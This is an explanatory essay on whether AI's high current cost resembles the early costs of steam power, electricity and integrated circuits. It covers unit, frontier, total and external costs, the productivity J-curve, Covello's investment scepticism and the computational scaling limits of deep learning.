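# What the early costs of past general-purpose technologies suggest about expensive AI

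## General-purpose technologies and the kinds of cost they bring

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving over a long period, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and many economists now propose artificial intelligence (AI) as another. In their early years, the older technologies were expensive, used large amounts of material and damaged the environment. AI is expensive now because it runs on specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Some people see that expense as evidence against the way engineers currently build AI. Others answer that any young technology is expensive, and cite steam and electricity as examples.

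Both sides need to say which cost they mean, and what they think is or isn't flawed, before the comparison can help them much. A more basic doubt is whether the technologies called "general-purpose" form a real class with a shared history.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, set out three criteria. The technology is pervasive, meaning that many other sectors use it as an input. It has inherent potential for technical improvement. And it has what they call innovational complementarities: when the technology gets better, research and development in the sectors that use it becomes more productive too. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in ChatGPT.)

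Electricity meets all three criteria, as Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey show in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. Its pervasiveness is easy to see from what stops working in a city-wide power cut. It improved over decades, through the magneto, the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and the transmission line. Its complementarities are most visible on the factory floor. In a steam-powered factory, a central shaft drove the machines, and those that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped to make Ford's assembly line possible. Much of the gain came from this new layout, which somebody had to invent separately.

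The light bulb makes a useful contrast. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that cheap bulbs made workplaces safer and easier to see in, so output per hour rose while firms were installing them. When every workplace had them, that source of growth was used up. The dynamo went on producing growth because people kept finding new things to do with it. (Even the bulb was not quite a dead end, they add, since demand for lighting led to central power stations.)

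This mutual dependence affects early costs. A better technology gives users a reason to invent applications, and more applications give producers a reason to improve the technology. But where producers and users deal with each other only through arm's-length market transactions, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg predict that both sides will innovate "too little, too late." A general-purpose technology might therefore look expensive and disappointing for years partly because nobody has yet worked out how to use it, whatever the state of the engineering.

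### Doubts about the category

The economic historian Alexander Field, who wrote *Does Economic History Need GPTs?*, thinks the class is too loose to be of much use. Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, reports his objection that the three criteria are far from straightforward on close inspection. Researchers have kept adding members to the class, including the water wheel, the factory system and chemical engineering. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, had already worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

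Bekar and colleagues quote Field's examples of the cotton gin, which had a single purpose but arguably enormous effects, and the felt-tipped pen, which is general-purpose but hardly matters. Field also asks whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to draw one lesson from their histories.

Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails a further test, because a true general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, but so is the boundary between an oligopoly and a competitive market, and economists still find both terms useful. That seems a fair defence of using the concept to build theories of growth, which is their purpose. The concept is less useful for predicting AI's costs. If Field is right, classing AI as a general-purpose technology does not show that it will start out expensive and then become cheap. Each comparison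 has to be justified by the cost history of the particular technology, because someone choosing freely from a long list can usually find one that supports the prediction they prefer.

The definition itself also biases the record, because it excludes candidates that stayed too costly to spread. Bekar and colleagues include an "initially crude" beginning among their six characteristics of general-purpose technologies, but they also say that a candidate must become efficient enough for much of the economy to adopt it. Hydrogen fuel cells, their example, had much of the right potential but never became efficient enough. We would therefore expect the technologies that qualified to have become affordable, and we can't estimate a newcomer's odds of doing the same from their record alone.

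In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) raise a different objection. They accept that AI is important but argue that it is better described as a large technical system than as a general-purpose technology. "Large technical system" is a term from the history of technology for "spatially extended and functionally integrated socio-technical networks", such as railways, telecommunications and energy supply. They argue that AI had many uses but was not widely used. In 2019, AI jobs made up at most 2.4% of US job postings in any sector, and only 2.8% of US firms reported using or testing machine learning in 2017. They also found that older methods could still do most of what AI did, so AI did not meet the requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes.

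The adoption figures are out of date because they predate ChatGPT. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) cite Census Bureau data showing that about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026. In a Gallup survey, half of US workers had used it at work by the end of 2025, though only 13% did so daily. The surveys measure different things, but AI has clearly spread a long way since Vannuccini and Prytkova wrote.

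Their argument about structure has held up better. AI depends on chips, algorithms and data together, and its users need different things from them. Makers of self-driving cars want chips that use little energy, while hospitals need access to medical records and want algorithms that doctors can understand. The improvement of any single component is therefore not a measure of AI's overall progress.

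If AI is a system of this kind, the right comparison is with a whole railway network or power grid rather than with a locomotive or a lamp. Two ideas from that literature bear on cost. The first is the load factor, a system's average output as a share of its maximum. A half-empty network is expensive per passenger however good its engineering, so high cost may only mean that the builders are ahead of demand, which helps those who defend today's AI. The second idea, momentum, helps their critics. A large system tends to carry on in its existing direction even under pressure to change, so its survival is weaker evidence that its builders chose well.

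Railways and electricity appear under both labels, so the two are not exclusive. Economists have not settled whether AI is a general-purpose technology. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume for the sake of argument that it is, but call the question open. Timothy Bresnahan, who helped to coin the concept, thought that AI did not yet qualify because its early commercial uses were narrow, though very profitable. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, holds that a wider role will require some new innovations. Baily and colleagues are more positive about generative AI, which produces text, images or code, though they described the evidence as "substantial" in the 2025 version of their paper and "suggestive" in the 2026 version. For a question about cost, the label probably matters less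 than whether the technology AI is compared with had costs of the same kind.

### Four kinds of cost

"AI is expensive" can be a claim about several different quantities.

**Unit cost** is the cost of a fixed amount of useful service, such as an hour of light or one solved task of set difficulty. Unit costs can be compared over time only if the service stays the same. Baily and colleagues give the example of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. In 2007 a $349 processor delivered 0.3 teraflops, or 0.3 trillion calculations per second. In 2024 a $299 processor delivered 15.1 teraflops. The price of a processor fell by only $50, while the price per teraflop fell from about $1,160 to about $20.

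**Frontier cost** is the cost of the best performance available at a given time. It can rise while unit cost falls, because the best performance available keeps changing.

**Total outlay** is everything people spend on the technology in a period, which is the unit cost multiplied by the amount used, plus investment for the future. **External cost** is harm or expense that falls on people who neither sell nor buy the product, such as those downwind of a power station.

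Suppose a computer service checks legal contracts. In its first year, the hardest job it can do is check a standard ten-page contract. Four years later it does that job far more cheaply, and a new version can also review all the paperwork for a company merger.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost (one standard contract) | $10 | $1 |
| Frontier cost (the hardest job the best version can do) | $10 | $50 |
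| Standard contracts checked | 1 million | 30 million |
| Merger reviews | none | 400,000 |
| Investment in new equipment | $5 million | $40 million |
| Total outlay | $15 million | $90 million |
| External cost (pollution damage) | $200,000 | $1 million |

The outlay in Year 5 is $30 million for contracts, $20 million for merger reviews and $40 million for equipment. Customers who have the same contract checked every year now pay a tenth of what they used to pay, while those who always want the most capable version pay five times as much per job. Total outlay has risen sixfold. The damage to the power station's neighbours has risen fivefold, although checking each standard contract now does much less harm than before. All of these people could give accurate accounts of what happened to "the cost" that contradict one another.

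External cost does not have to change in step with total outlay, either. If the power company had paid for filters that cut the damage by 90%, external cost in Year 5 would be $100,000, half the Year 1 figure, and every other number in the table would be the same.

The supplier's price doesn't include the cost to adopters of rearranging their own work, as the factory owners had to do. Economists call these changes "co-invention." Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals with plenty of health-IT workers nearby eventually saved money, while those without them had substantially higher costs and little benefit, even six years later.

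Defining a unit for AI requires a few terms. Training builds an AI model once, by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a large amount of data, and inference runs the finished model each time someone uses it. Models process and produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and suppliers usually charge per token.

Tokens are a convenient billing unit but a poor measure of service. Baily and colleagues note that some recent models are designed to do more work at inference, writing out intermediate steps to reach a better answer. The cost of an answer can then rise even as the price of a token falls. If the longer answer solves a problem that the shorter one got wrong, the user isn't necessarily worse off. The cost per solved task, at a fixed difficulty, is a fairer measure but harder to collect.

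### Technology, approach and design

The word "flawed" also needs clarifying, because it could describe a technology (such as AI or steam power), its approach (the general method by which it works) or its design (one particular way of carrying out that method).

The current approach to AI is to train large neural networks, flexible mathematical models that find patterns in examples, using large amounts of data and computing. Earlier systems, such as the medical program MYCIN and IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, followed explicit rules. The dominant neural-network design is the transformer, which dates from 2017 and identifies which parts of a text are relevant to which others. The design can change while the approach stays the same. Mamba, a 2023 alternative that Baily and colleagues mention, is still a neural network that learns from data, but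 it needs less computation than the original transformer on long inputs.

A flaw in the design is the least serious kind, because engineers can replace the costly part and the rest of the investment keeps much of its value. If the approach is flawed, better designs will only delay the trouble, and the money would be better spent looking for another method. Calling the technology itself flawed amounts to a claim that no method of doing the job will ever be worth its cost. Evidence of a flawed design does not show that the approach or the technology is flawed, and critics of AI's expense do not always say which of the three they mean.

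An approach can be hard to distinguish from a design, even with two centuries of hindsight. Nuvolari divides the history of the steam engine into a low-pressure period, which Newcomen and Watt established, and a high-pressure one that began around the start of the nineteenth century. The engines looked much alike, but engineers' knowledge and practice had changed. Many engineers resisted the idea of high-pressure steam, and their resistance delayed its adoption more than technical difficulties did. The high-pressure engine could be counted as the old approach succeeding or as a new approach that displaced it. Anyone who counts how often "the first approach" survived has to choose between these interpretations and should state the choice.

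### Where the three views part

People hold three views about the expense of AI. The first is that early costs are high because the technology is immature, and that they will fall with experience. The second is that the high cost comes from a flaw in the approach. The third is that a falling price can mislead, because some of the cost has moved to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

They disagree about how often expensive technologies became cheap in the past, whether engineers got there by improving the first design or by replacing it, and who paid for the networks in the meantime. They also disagree about whether AI's unit cost is falling and how its demand for electricity, water and chips affects everyone else. Nor do they always mean the same kind of cost. A steep fall in unit cost would support the view that AI is expensive because it is immature, and weaken the view that the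 approach is flawed. It would not bear on the claim that other people are paying, which is about external cost and needs separate evidence.

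## The view that high early cost is a sign of immaturity

People who hold this view agree that AI is expensive, but argue that most important technologies were also expensive when they were as new as AI is now, and that AI's current cost is therefore a poor guide to its future cost.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that new technologies "typically come into the world in a very primitive condition" and that their eventual uses depend on a long process of improvement. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and relied on 18,000 vacuum tubes working at once, so it was bound to be unreliable. Before 1950, the prevailing opinion was that a few computers could probably satisfy world demand. Rosenberg thinks that may have been about right for machines like ENIAC, but the forecasters wrongly assumed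 that computers would stay like that.

Experts made the same mistake about jet engines. In 1940, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while piston engines weighed just over one. Within a year, British engineers were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg adds that about 80% of research and development spending goes into improving existing products, so companies routinely pay for later improvement.

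A crude and costly start doesn't rule out a cheap future, but it doesn't make one likely either. Rosenberg, who was writing about uncertainty, says that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. He chose his examples for their economic importance, and Edgerton (2008) points out that histories of invention in general cover only some of the technologies that later succeeded. Rosenberg's own counterexample is Concorde, which flew superbly and cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

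In Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), a set of interviews and essays on whether AI spending would pay off, Kash Rangan, a software analyst at the bank, argued that the cost of AI would change, "just as it always has in the past." He accepted that AI was expensive, and said the human brain was 10,000 times more effective than AI per unit of power on cognitive tasks. His example of falling costs was a Sun Microsystems server that sold for $64,000 in 1997. Within three years, buyers could match it for about $1,280, a fiftieth of the cost, by combining x86 processors, the kind found in ordinary PCs, with the free operating system Linux and the database program MySQL. Cheap servers then made cloud computing affordable, along with the thousands of applications that run on it.

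"Always" is too strong, and Rangan's colleague Joseph Briggs wrote only that the cost of new technologies "tends to fall rapidly over time". Another colleague, Jim Covello, rejects the comparison altogether. The Sun example also shows a cheaper design taking over the job from Sun's server, rather than that server becoming fifty times cheaper.

The heads of two AI companies have put numbers on the same prediction. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. A month earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of reaching a given quality of model was falling about fourfold a year. Amodei added that companies tend to spend the savings, and more, on training better models. If so, the cost of a given capability falls while the cost of the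 most advanced models and total spending rise. Both men need investors to believe them, so measured prices are better evidence than their claims.

### Steam and the cost of coal

The steam engine has the longest cost record of the usual examples, because its fuel bill was large enough that engineers measured it carefully.

In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a squirt of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Air pressure then pushed the piston down, and a beam lifted the pump on the other side. Each squirt also chilled the cylinder, so the engine burned a great deal of coal reheating the metal before it could do any more work.

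Engineers rated engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on one bushel of coal. One horsepower sustained for an hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds of work, so if a bushel weighs 84 pounds, the pounds of coal burned per horsepower-hour are 84 × 1.98 million ÷ duty. The conversions are approximate because the weight of a bushel varied from place to place. The duties below come from Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001), except those for the Newcastle engines, which come from William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844).

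| Engine | Duty (million foot-pounds per bushel) | Coal per horsepower-hour (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen engines at Newcastle, average, 1769 | 5.6 | 30 |
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 17.6 |
| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 | 9.2 |
| Watt's established design | 26 | 6.4 |
| Cornish engines, average, by 1844 | over 50 | about 3.3 |
| Best Cornish engines, by 1844 | over 100 | under 1.7 |

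John Smeaton improved the proportions of Newcomen's design by building a small model and varying one component at a time. James Watt changed the design itself. His engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), Smeaton tested a Watt engine and found that it burned 8.8 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, half as much as his own best engine.

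The Cornish engine, which Richard Trevithick introduced in 1812, was a Watt engine that ran on high-pressure steam. Later operators cut off the steam earlier in the stroke and let its expansion finish the stroke. They also enlarged the boilers, improved the pumps and took great care to prevent heat loss. Pole found it difficult to say who had made which improvement, or when.

Allen (2010) reports in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that coal use fell from 44 pounds per horsepower-hour in 1727 to 3 pounds in 1847, a cut of 93%. Ordinary engines were less efficient than the best ones. Pole reports that seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall averaged a duty of 19.6 million in 1793, well short of the 26 million the design could reach.

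The first engines ran mainly at coal mines because the mines needed drainage and had almost free fuel. Allen quotes the engineer John Desaguliers, who observed in 1744 that the engines burned refuse coal that the mines could not have sold. The tin and copper mines of Cornwall flooded too, but their coal came by sea from Wales and Bristol and then inland by mule, and it was taxed until 1741. A large engine could burn 12 tons a day, or 80 mule loads. The Cornish Mining World Heritage Site's *Engineers and inventors* counts only five Newcomen engines in Cornwall by 1727 and about 20 by 1740. Mill owners had another reason to keep using waterwheels, since the engine's motion was too jerky to drive most machinery.

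Allen says that the famous early machines of the Industrial Revolution "just barely paid their way", even at British prices. As engineers made steam engines more efficient, the price of coal mattered less, and once an engine needed only 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, that price was no longer an obstacle anywhere. Those who see AI's high cost as a sign of immaturity can fairly take encouragement from this, since a steam engine in the 1720s would have lost money in most of the places where steam later became normal.

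Experience alone did not bring costs down. Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton found their first important market in Cornwall, where expensive coal made an efficient engine valuable, and they charged mine owners a third of the money saved on fuel. They also refused to license the patent and obstructed rivals such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781. When the patent expired in 1800, the mine owners stopped paying the fees and let their engines deteriorate. Nuvolari dates the recovery to 1811, when a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design and fuel use of each engine. Many investors held shares in several mines, so they gained when the whole district improved, and engineers could use good results to win new commissions. Efficiency then rose much faster than it had under the patent.

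The full cost of steam power fell more slowly than the use of coal. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates the annual cost of one horsepower, including fuel, labour, interest and wear. It was £33.5 for a Newcomen engine at a mine in 1760 and £20.4 for an engine in a Lancashire textile mill in 1800. It was still £20.4 in 1830, then fell to £13.4 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. The cost therefore fell by four-fifths after 1830, although the lack of progress over the previous thirty years could have led an observer to conclude that the steam engine was a mature technology.

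### Integrated circuits and the buyers who could not wait

An integrated circuit is a single silicon chip that holds several transistors and the connections between them. In a 1971 study of the semiconductor industry, the economist John Tilton put its average US price at $50 in 1962, $8.33 in 1965 and $2.33 in 1968, a fall of about 40% a year. At that rate the price halved about every sixteen months, while the full cost of steam power took around fifty years to halve.

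A $50 chip that did the work of a few transistors was too expensive for a radio or an office computer, but it was worth buying for a missile, where every ounce reduced the range and every soldered joint could fail. The US Air Force chose integrated circuits for the guidance computer of its Minuteman II missile, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose them for the computer that would steer the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. By the summer of 1963, according to James Tomayko's NASA history *Computers in Spaceflight*, Apollo prototypes were using 60% of all the integrated circuits made in the United States. The Minuteman program became the larger customer as the missile went into production. In Tilton's figures, military and space buyers took the entire output in 1962, 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968.

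These orders reduced the price mainly by giving manufacturers practice. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a thin slice of silicon, and in the early years most of the chips on a slice did not work. Suppose a slice costs $100 to process and holds 100 chips. If 5 work, each working chip has cost $20. If the manufacturer learns to keep out dust and align the patterns so that 50 work, each costs $2, with no change to the chip's design. Manufacturers had to make many chips to learn this, and for several years only the government would buy that many at the going price.

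Minuteman and Apollo were among the first customers for the integrated circuit, as coal mines were for the Newcomen engine. These customers had a need so pressing, or an input so cheap, that a poor and expensive machine was still worth having. People who think AI is immature can look for similar customers now, such as software companies whose programmers' time is expensive. But a patient buyer can also support a technology that never becomes cheap, as the British and French governments did with Concorde. The integrated circuit is a good precedent because its price fell quickly while the government was still the main customer, and private buyers then took over.

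### Electricity and the factory built for steam

Electric power shows a different kind of immaturity, in which the machine works well but its users are not ready for it. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. One of them, Robert Solow, had joked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said much the same of the dynamo.

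Usable dynamos were available by the early 1880s. At first, many factory owners who bought electric power replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the rest of the building as it was. The motor turned the same overhead shafts, which drove the same machines through the same leather belts. This saved some fuel, but the shafts still wasted energy in friction.

The large gains came when separate motors let owners rearrange their machines. Without heavy shafting to support, a factory could also be a light, single-storey building with windows in the roof, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the others. But owners usually needed a new factory to get these benefits, and few would tear down a sound one. Rosenberg, drawing on David, notes that the early adopters were mostly industries building plants for the first time, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and electrical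 machinery itself. The share of US factories using electric power rose from 25% in 1910 to 75% in 1930. Productivity did not rise markedly until the 1920s, some forty years after the dynamo.

Steam took even longer to add much to productivity, about eighty years from Watt's engine. Crafts estimates that it added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830, and 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870. The reasons for the lag were partly different. Steam stayed too expensive for many users until high-pressure engines improved. Partly because waterwheels were also getting cheaper, steam did not undercut them in most parts of the United States until the 1850s.

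### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned David's account into a general model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Productivity is output divided by the labour and capital used to produce it. When a company adopts a general-purpose technology, some of its staff switch from producing goods to developing new procedures, training colleagues or reorganising data. Economists call the results intangible assets. National statistics count the staff's hours as an input but mostly miss the assets the staff create.

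Suppose an insurance company has 100 staff who settle 100,000 claims a year. It buys new software, and for one year 10 of the staff work full-time on redesigning how the office works. The other 90 settle 90,000 claims. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the company now has a new method it can use for years. If statisticians counted that method as output, valued at the 10,000 claims the 10 staff would otherwise have settled, they would record no fall.

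In the second year all 100 staff return to claims and settle 115,000, so measured productivity is 15% above where it started. This time the figure is somewhat too high, because part of the gain is a return on the first year's unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

Agrawal and colleagues report that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors studied companies in many industries and found that measured productivity fell in the first years after an investment in information technology and rose later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity as a whole at the end of 2017 would be about 15.9% above the official level if it were corrected for hidden investment linked to computers and software.

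Investors' returns can follow a similar path. In the Goldman Sachs collection, the internet analyst Eric Sheridan recalls that the Netscape browser appeared in the mid-1990s, but investment in the early web did not earn a positive return until the late 2000s or early 2010s. The wave of mobile investment that began in 2006 paid off in six or seven years.

### Whether the J-curve can excuse anything

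A sceptic can object that this theory could be used to defend any disappointing technology. In the insurance example, if the 10 staff had wasted their year and the new procedures were useless, the first-year figures would be the same, with 100 staff, 90,000 claims and a 10% fall. Early losses therefore don't show whether the hidden investment is valuable. History doesn't supply a deadline either, because the upturn took forty years for electricity and about eighty for steam, and a prediction that allows eighty years can't be disproved in time to matter.

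Defenders of the J-curve can reply that hidden investment has effects that can be detected outside the productivity figures. If the theory is right, companies that reorganise around a technology should eventually do better than companies that merely buy it, and researchers can check this long before productivity rises across the whole economy. Among American hospitals that adopted electronic records, only those with plenty of health-IT workers nearby eventually saved money, as the theory predicts. But an early dip does not guarantee a recovery, since the other hospitals had still not saved money after six years.

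The stock market provides a second trace of the hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate its size partly from how far a company's market value exceeds the value of its recorded assets. This is reasonable for the past, when later profits can confirm the price, but close to circular during a boom, when the investors' optimism is what is in dispute. It counts in the method's favour that it finds J-curves of different sizes, with a substantial effect for software and a smaller one for computer hardware.

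The reply works as a defence of the theory, which researchers can test against company records, but it is less useful for forecasting AI's future. A dip in productivity is weak evidence that a technology has failed, and no evidence that it will succeed. The J-curve explains why adopters may see poor returns for years, but it gives no reason for the cost of a fixed task to stop falling, so a defender of AI cannot cite it if that cost stalls.

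### What would count against the view

If AI is expensive because it is immature, the cost of a fixed task at a fixed quality should keep falling as producers gain experience. Use should spread from customers with unusual needs to customers with ordinary ones, as earlier technologies did from coal mines to cotton mills and from missiles to office computers. Companies that rebuild their work around AI should also begin to outperform those that add it to existing routines, even while the average return is poor.

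A long stall in unit cost would refute this view if output was growing and several producers were competing, but a rise in frontier cost or total outlay would not. How long the stall must last is a matter of judgement. Steam costs in Lancashire stayed flat for thirty years and then fell again, although Cornish engineers were making visible progress for much of that time. A stall everywhere at once would be much stronger evidence against the view than a stall in one industry. It would also be much stronger evidence if prices turned out to have fallen only because suppliers were selling at a loss, or if companies that had fully reorganised around AI gained no more than the rest.

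The prediction that AI will get cheaper also needs a rate. The cost of steam power fell by about 1.4% a year, and that of integrated circuits by about 40%. Sheridan was unusual in giving a timeframe when he said in 2024 that he could become more concerned if large consumer applications did not appear within six to eighteen months. AI has spread widely since then, though wide use does not guarantee a return on the investment. The rate matters most to those paying for the equipment. If AI's costs fell only as fast as steam power's, those who call it immature would eventually be right, but the people who had financed chips that last only a few years would have lost their money long before.

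## The view that high early cost shows a flaw in the approach

Jim Covello, the head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, gave the best-known version of this view in a June 2024 interview for the bank. He called the idea that technology typically starts out expensive and then gets cheaper "revisionist history". His argument was mostly about business. Some computer scientists argue on more technical grounds that neural networks need so much computing because of the way they learn.

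### Covello's argument in 2024

Goldman expected companies to spend more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure within several years, and Covello asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He thought replacing low-wage workers with very costly technology was the opposite of every technology transition he had followed in thirty years. To earn the money back, AI would have to solve complex problems, which he said it "isn't designed to do".

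He did not expect falling costs to help much. He said the internet was cheap from its first day, since Amazon could undercut the bookseller Barnes & Noble because it had no shops to pay for. Chips got cheaper only because rivals such as Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) forced Intel to cut its costs, and Nvidia had no comparable rival in the processors that run AI. Prices can rise without competition. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and by 2024 some of its machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars, up from tens of millions twenty years earlier.

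Smartphones had also come with a roadmap. Covello sat through hundreds of presentations about them in the early 2000s and recalled speakers correctly predicting that phones would replace the clunky navigation units in rental cars. He saw no similar roadmap for AI. Finally, he noted that AI could update the historical data in Goldman's company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

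### Testing the history

Amazon's customers got low prices from the start. But online bookselling was a new use for computers and networks that had already gone through decades of high costs, so ENIAC is the fairer comparison for AI. Low prices did not bring investors a quick return either, since Amazon opened in 1995 and did not make a full-year profit until 2003. As a general claim about the past, "revisionist history" is wrong. The first handheld mobile phone cost nearly $4,000, and mobile phones, steam engines and integrated circuits all started out expensive and became cheap. It is harder to say how often expensive technologies follow this path.

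Covello's argument about competition is stronger, although his example is too narrow. The average price of an integrated circuit fell by 95% between 1962 and 1968, the year Intel was founded. But several other manufacturers were competing by then, and the history of steam also supports him. Boulton and Watt obstructed their rivals, and Cornish engines improved much faster once Watt's patent had expired and engineers were comparing results.

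The lithography example wrongly treats the price of a machine as the cost of what it makes. ASML's machines have become more expensive, but they print far smaller circuits. Over roughly the same years, the price of a teraflop on a consumer graphics processor fell by about 98%. Nvidia can charge much more for data-centre chips, so Covello's worry about its pricing power is still valid, but more expensive chipmaking tools do not necessarily make computing more expensive.

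People tend to remember the roadmaps that proved correct. The computer advanced even though forecasters before 1950 had no good roadmap for it.

The sixfold cost is his most useful claim because it compares two ways of doing the same job. But it is a single measurement, and how long such a gap lasts depends on how fast costs fall.

| If the cost of AI fell as fast as | Time for a sixfold gap to close |
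|---|---|
| Steam power, 1.4% a year | 127 years |
| Integrated circuits in the 1960s, 40% a year | 3.5 years |
| Amodei's guess, fourfold a year | 16 months |
| Altman's claim, tenfold a year | 9 months |

These figures are based on the assumption that the cost of doing the job by hand stays the same. They also show that we can learn little from the starting cost alone.

### What Covello had changed by 2026

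In Goldman Sachs' June 2026 podcast *The AI Investment Boom*, Covello began by describing his mistakes. Consumers had adopted AI far faster than he expected. He had also predicted that the large cloud companies would cut their spending if their shares lagged for long enough, but the shares lagged and the companies spent more. He added that the technology had made "incredible progress".

A month earlier, in Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026), he had written that the models' capability was "not what's holding back successful enterprise use cases". By August, in Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the AI Investment Landscape* (2026), he thought AI could become one of the most transformative technologies of our lifetime.

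Later results have largely refuted the 2024 premise that AI could not solve complex problems. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the OpenAI model set a record on the mathematics part of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. During 2026, AI systems also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But proving a very hard theorem may not earn anyone money, so these results don't answer Covello's question about returns.

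He had become, if anything, more sceptical about returns. Most consumers used free versions, and he said that in many ways companies were losing more money on AI than they had been two years before. Chipmakers were making record profits at the expense of their customers, whereas the two had prospered together in every earlier cycle he had covered. Lichtenberg (2026), in *At some point you've got to make money*, also reports a widely cited finding from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that 95% of organisations had seen no return on their AI pilots.

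Covello's explanation for the poor returns had changed, though. He now blamed company data that was too disorganised for AI to use, and firms that sent simple work to expensive models. Those are problems with how firms adopt the technology, much like those of factory owners who put electric motors in buildings designed for steam power. The productivity J-curve predicts such problems. Covello's remaining disagreement with the optimists is largely about how long investors can wait for returns.

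### Why accuracy takes so much computing

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is expensive "by design". Their argument is technical and doesn't depend on what anyone charges.

They began with parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples. Noisy Student, the leading image-recognition system of the time, had 480 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. To keep this surplus, engineers have to add parameters as they add examples. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so doubling both takes about four times the computing.

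The other half of the derivation comes from statistics. A model's average error can shrink, at best, in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. Writing *n* for the number of examples, *C* for computing and *k* for the factor by which the error shrinks:

- *C* grows as *n*²
- *n* grows as *k*²
- *C* therefore grows as *k*⁴

Halving the error takes at least 16 times the computing, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 10,000 times.

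Engineers accept this because the surplus makes the network flexible. Thompson and his co-authors illustrated the trade-off with a simulation in which 10 factors out of a possible 1,000 determined the answer. A model given the right 10 in advance needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A flexible model that included all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations, or 175 with a technique that discourages the use of unnecessary factors. That technique reduced the data needed far more than the computing. A model built on expert knowledge therefore needs far less data and computing when that knowledge is complete. But if the experts leave out a factor that matters, their model stops improving, and with enough data the flexible one overtakes it.

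Actual systems needed more computing than the theoretical minimum. The team collected 1,058 research papers and compared computing with accuracy on several standard tests. On ImageNet, which asks a system to name the object in a photograph, computing grew with about the ninth power of the improvement (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9). At that rate, halving the error takes 512 times the computing.

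*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of NASNet-A, a 2018 model that made half as many errors as AlexNet had in 2012 but used more than 1,000 times as much computing. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase in computing. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which costs money.

### How the forecasts fared

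The best ImageNet error rate in 2020 was 11.5%, and a model that good cost about $1 million to train. Thompson and his co-authors projected that if the trend continued, the error rate would reach 5% in 2025, but training that model would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They did not expect anyone to pay that, and concluded that progress would slow unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

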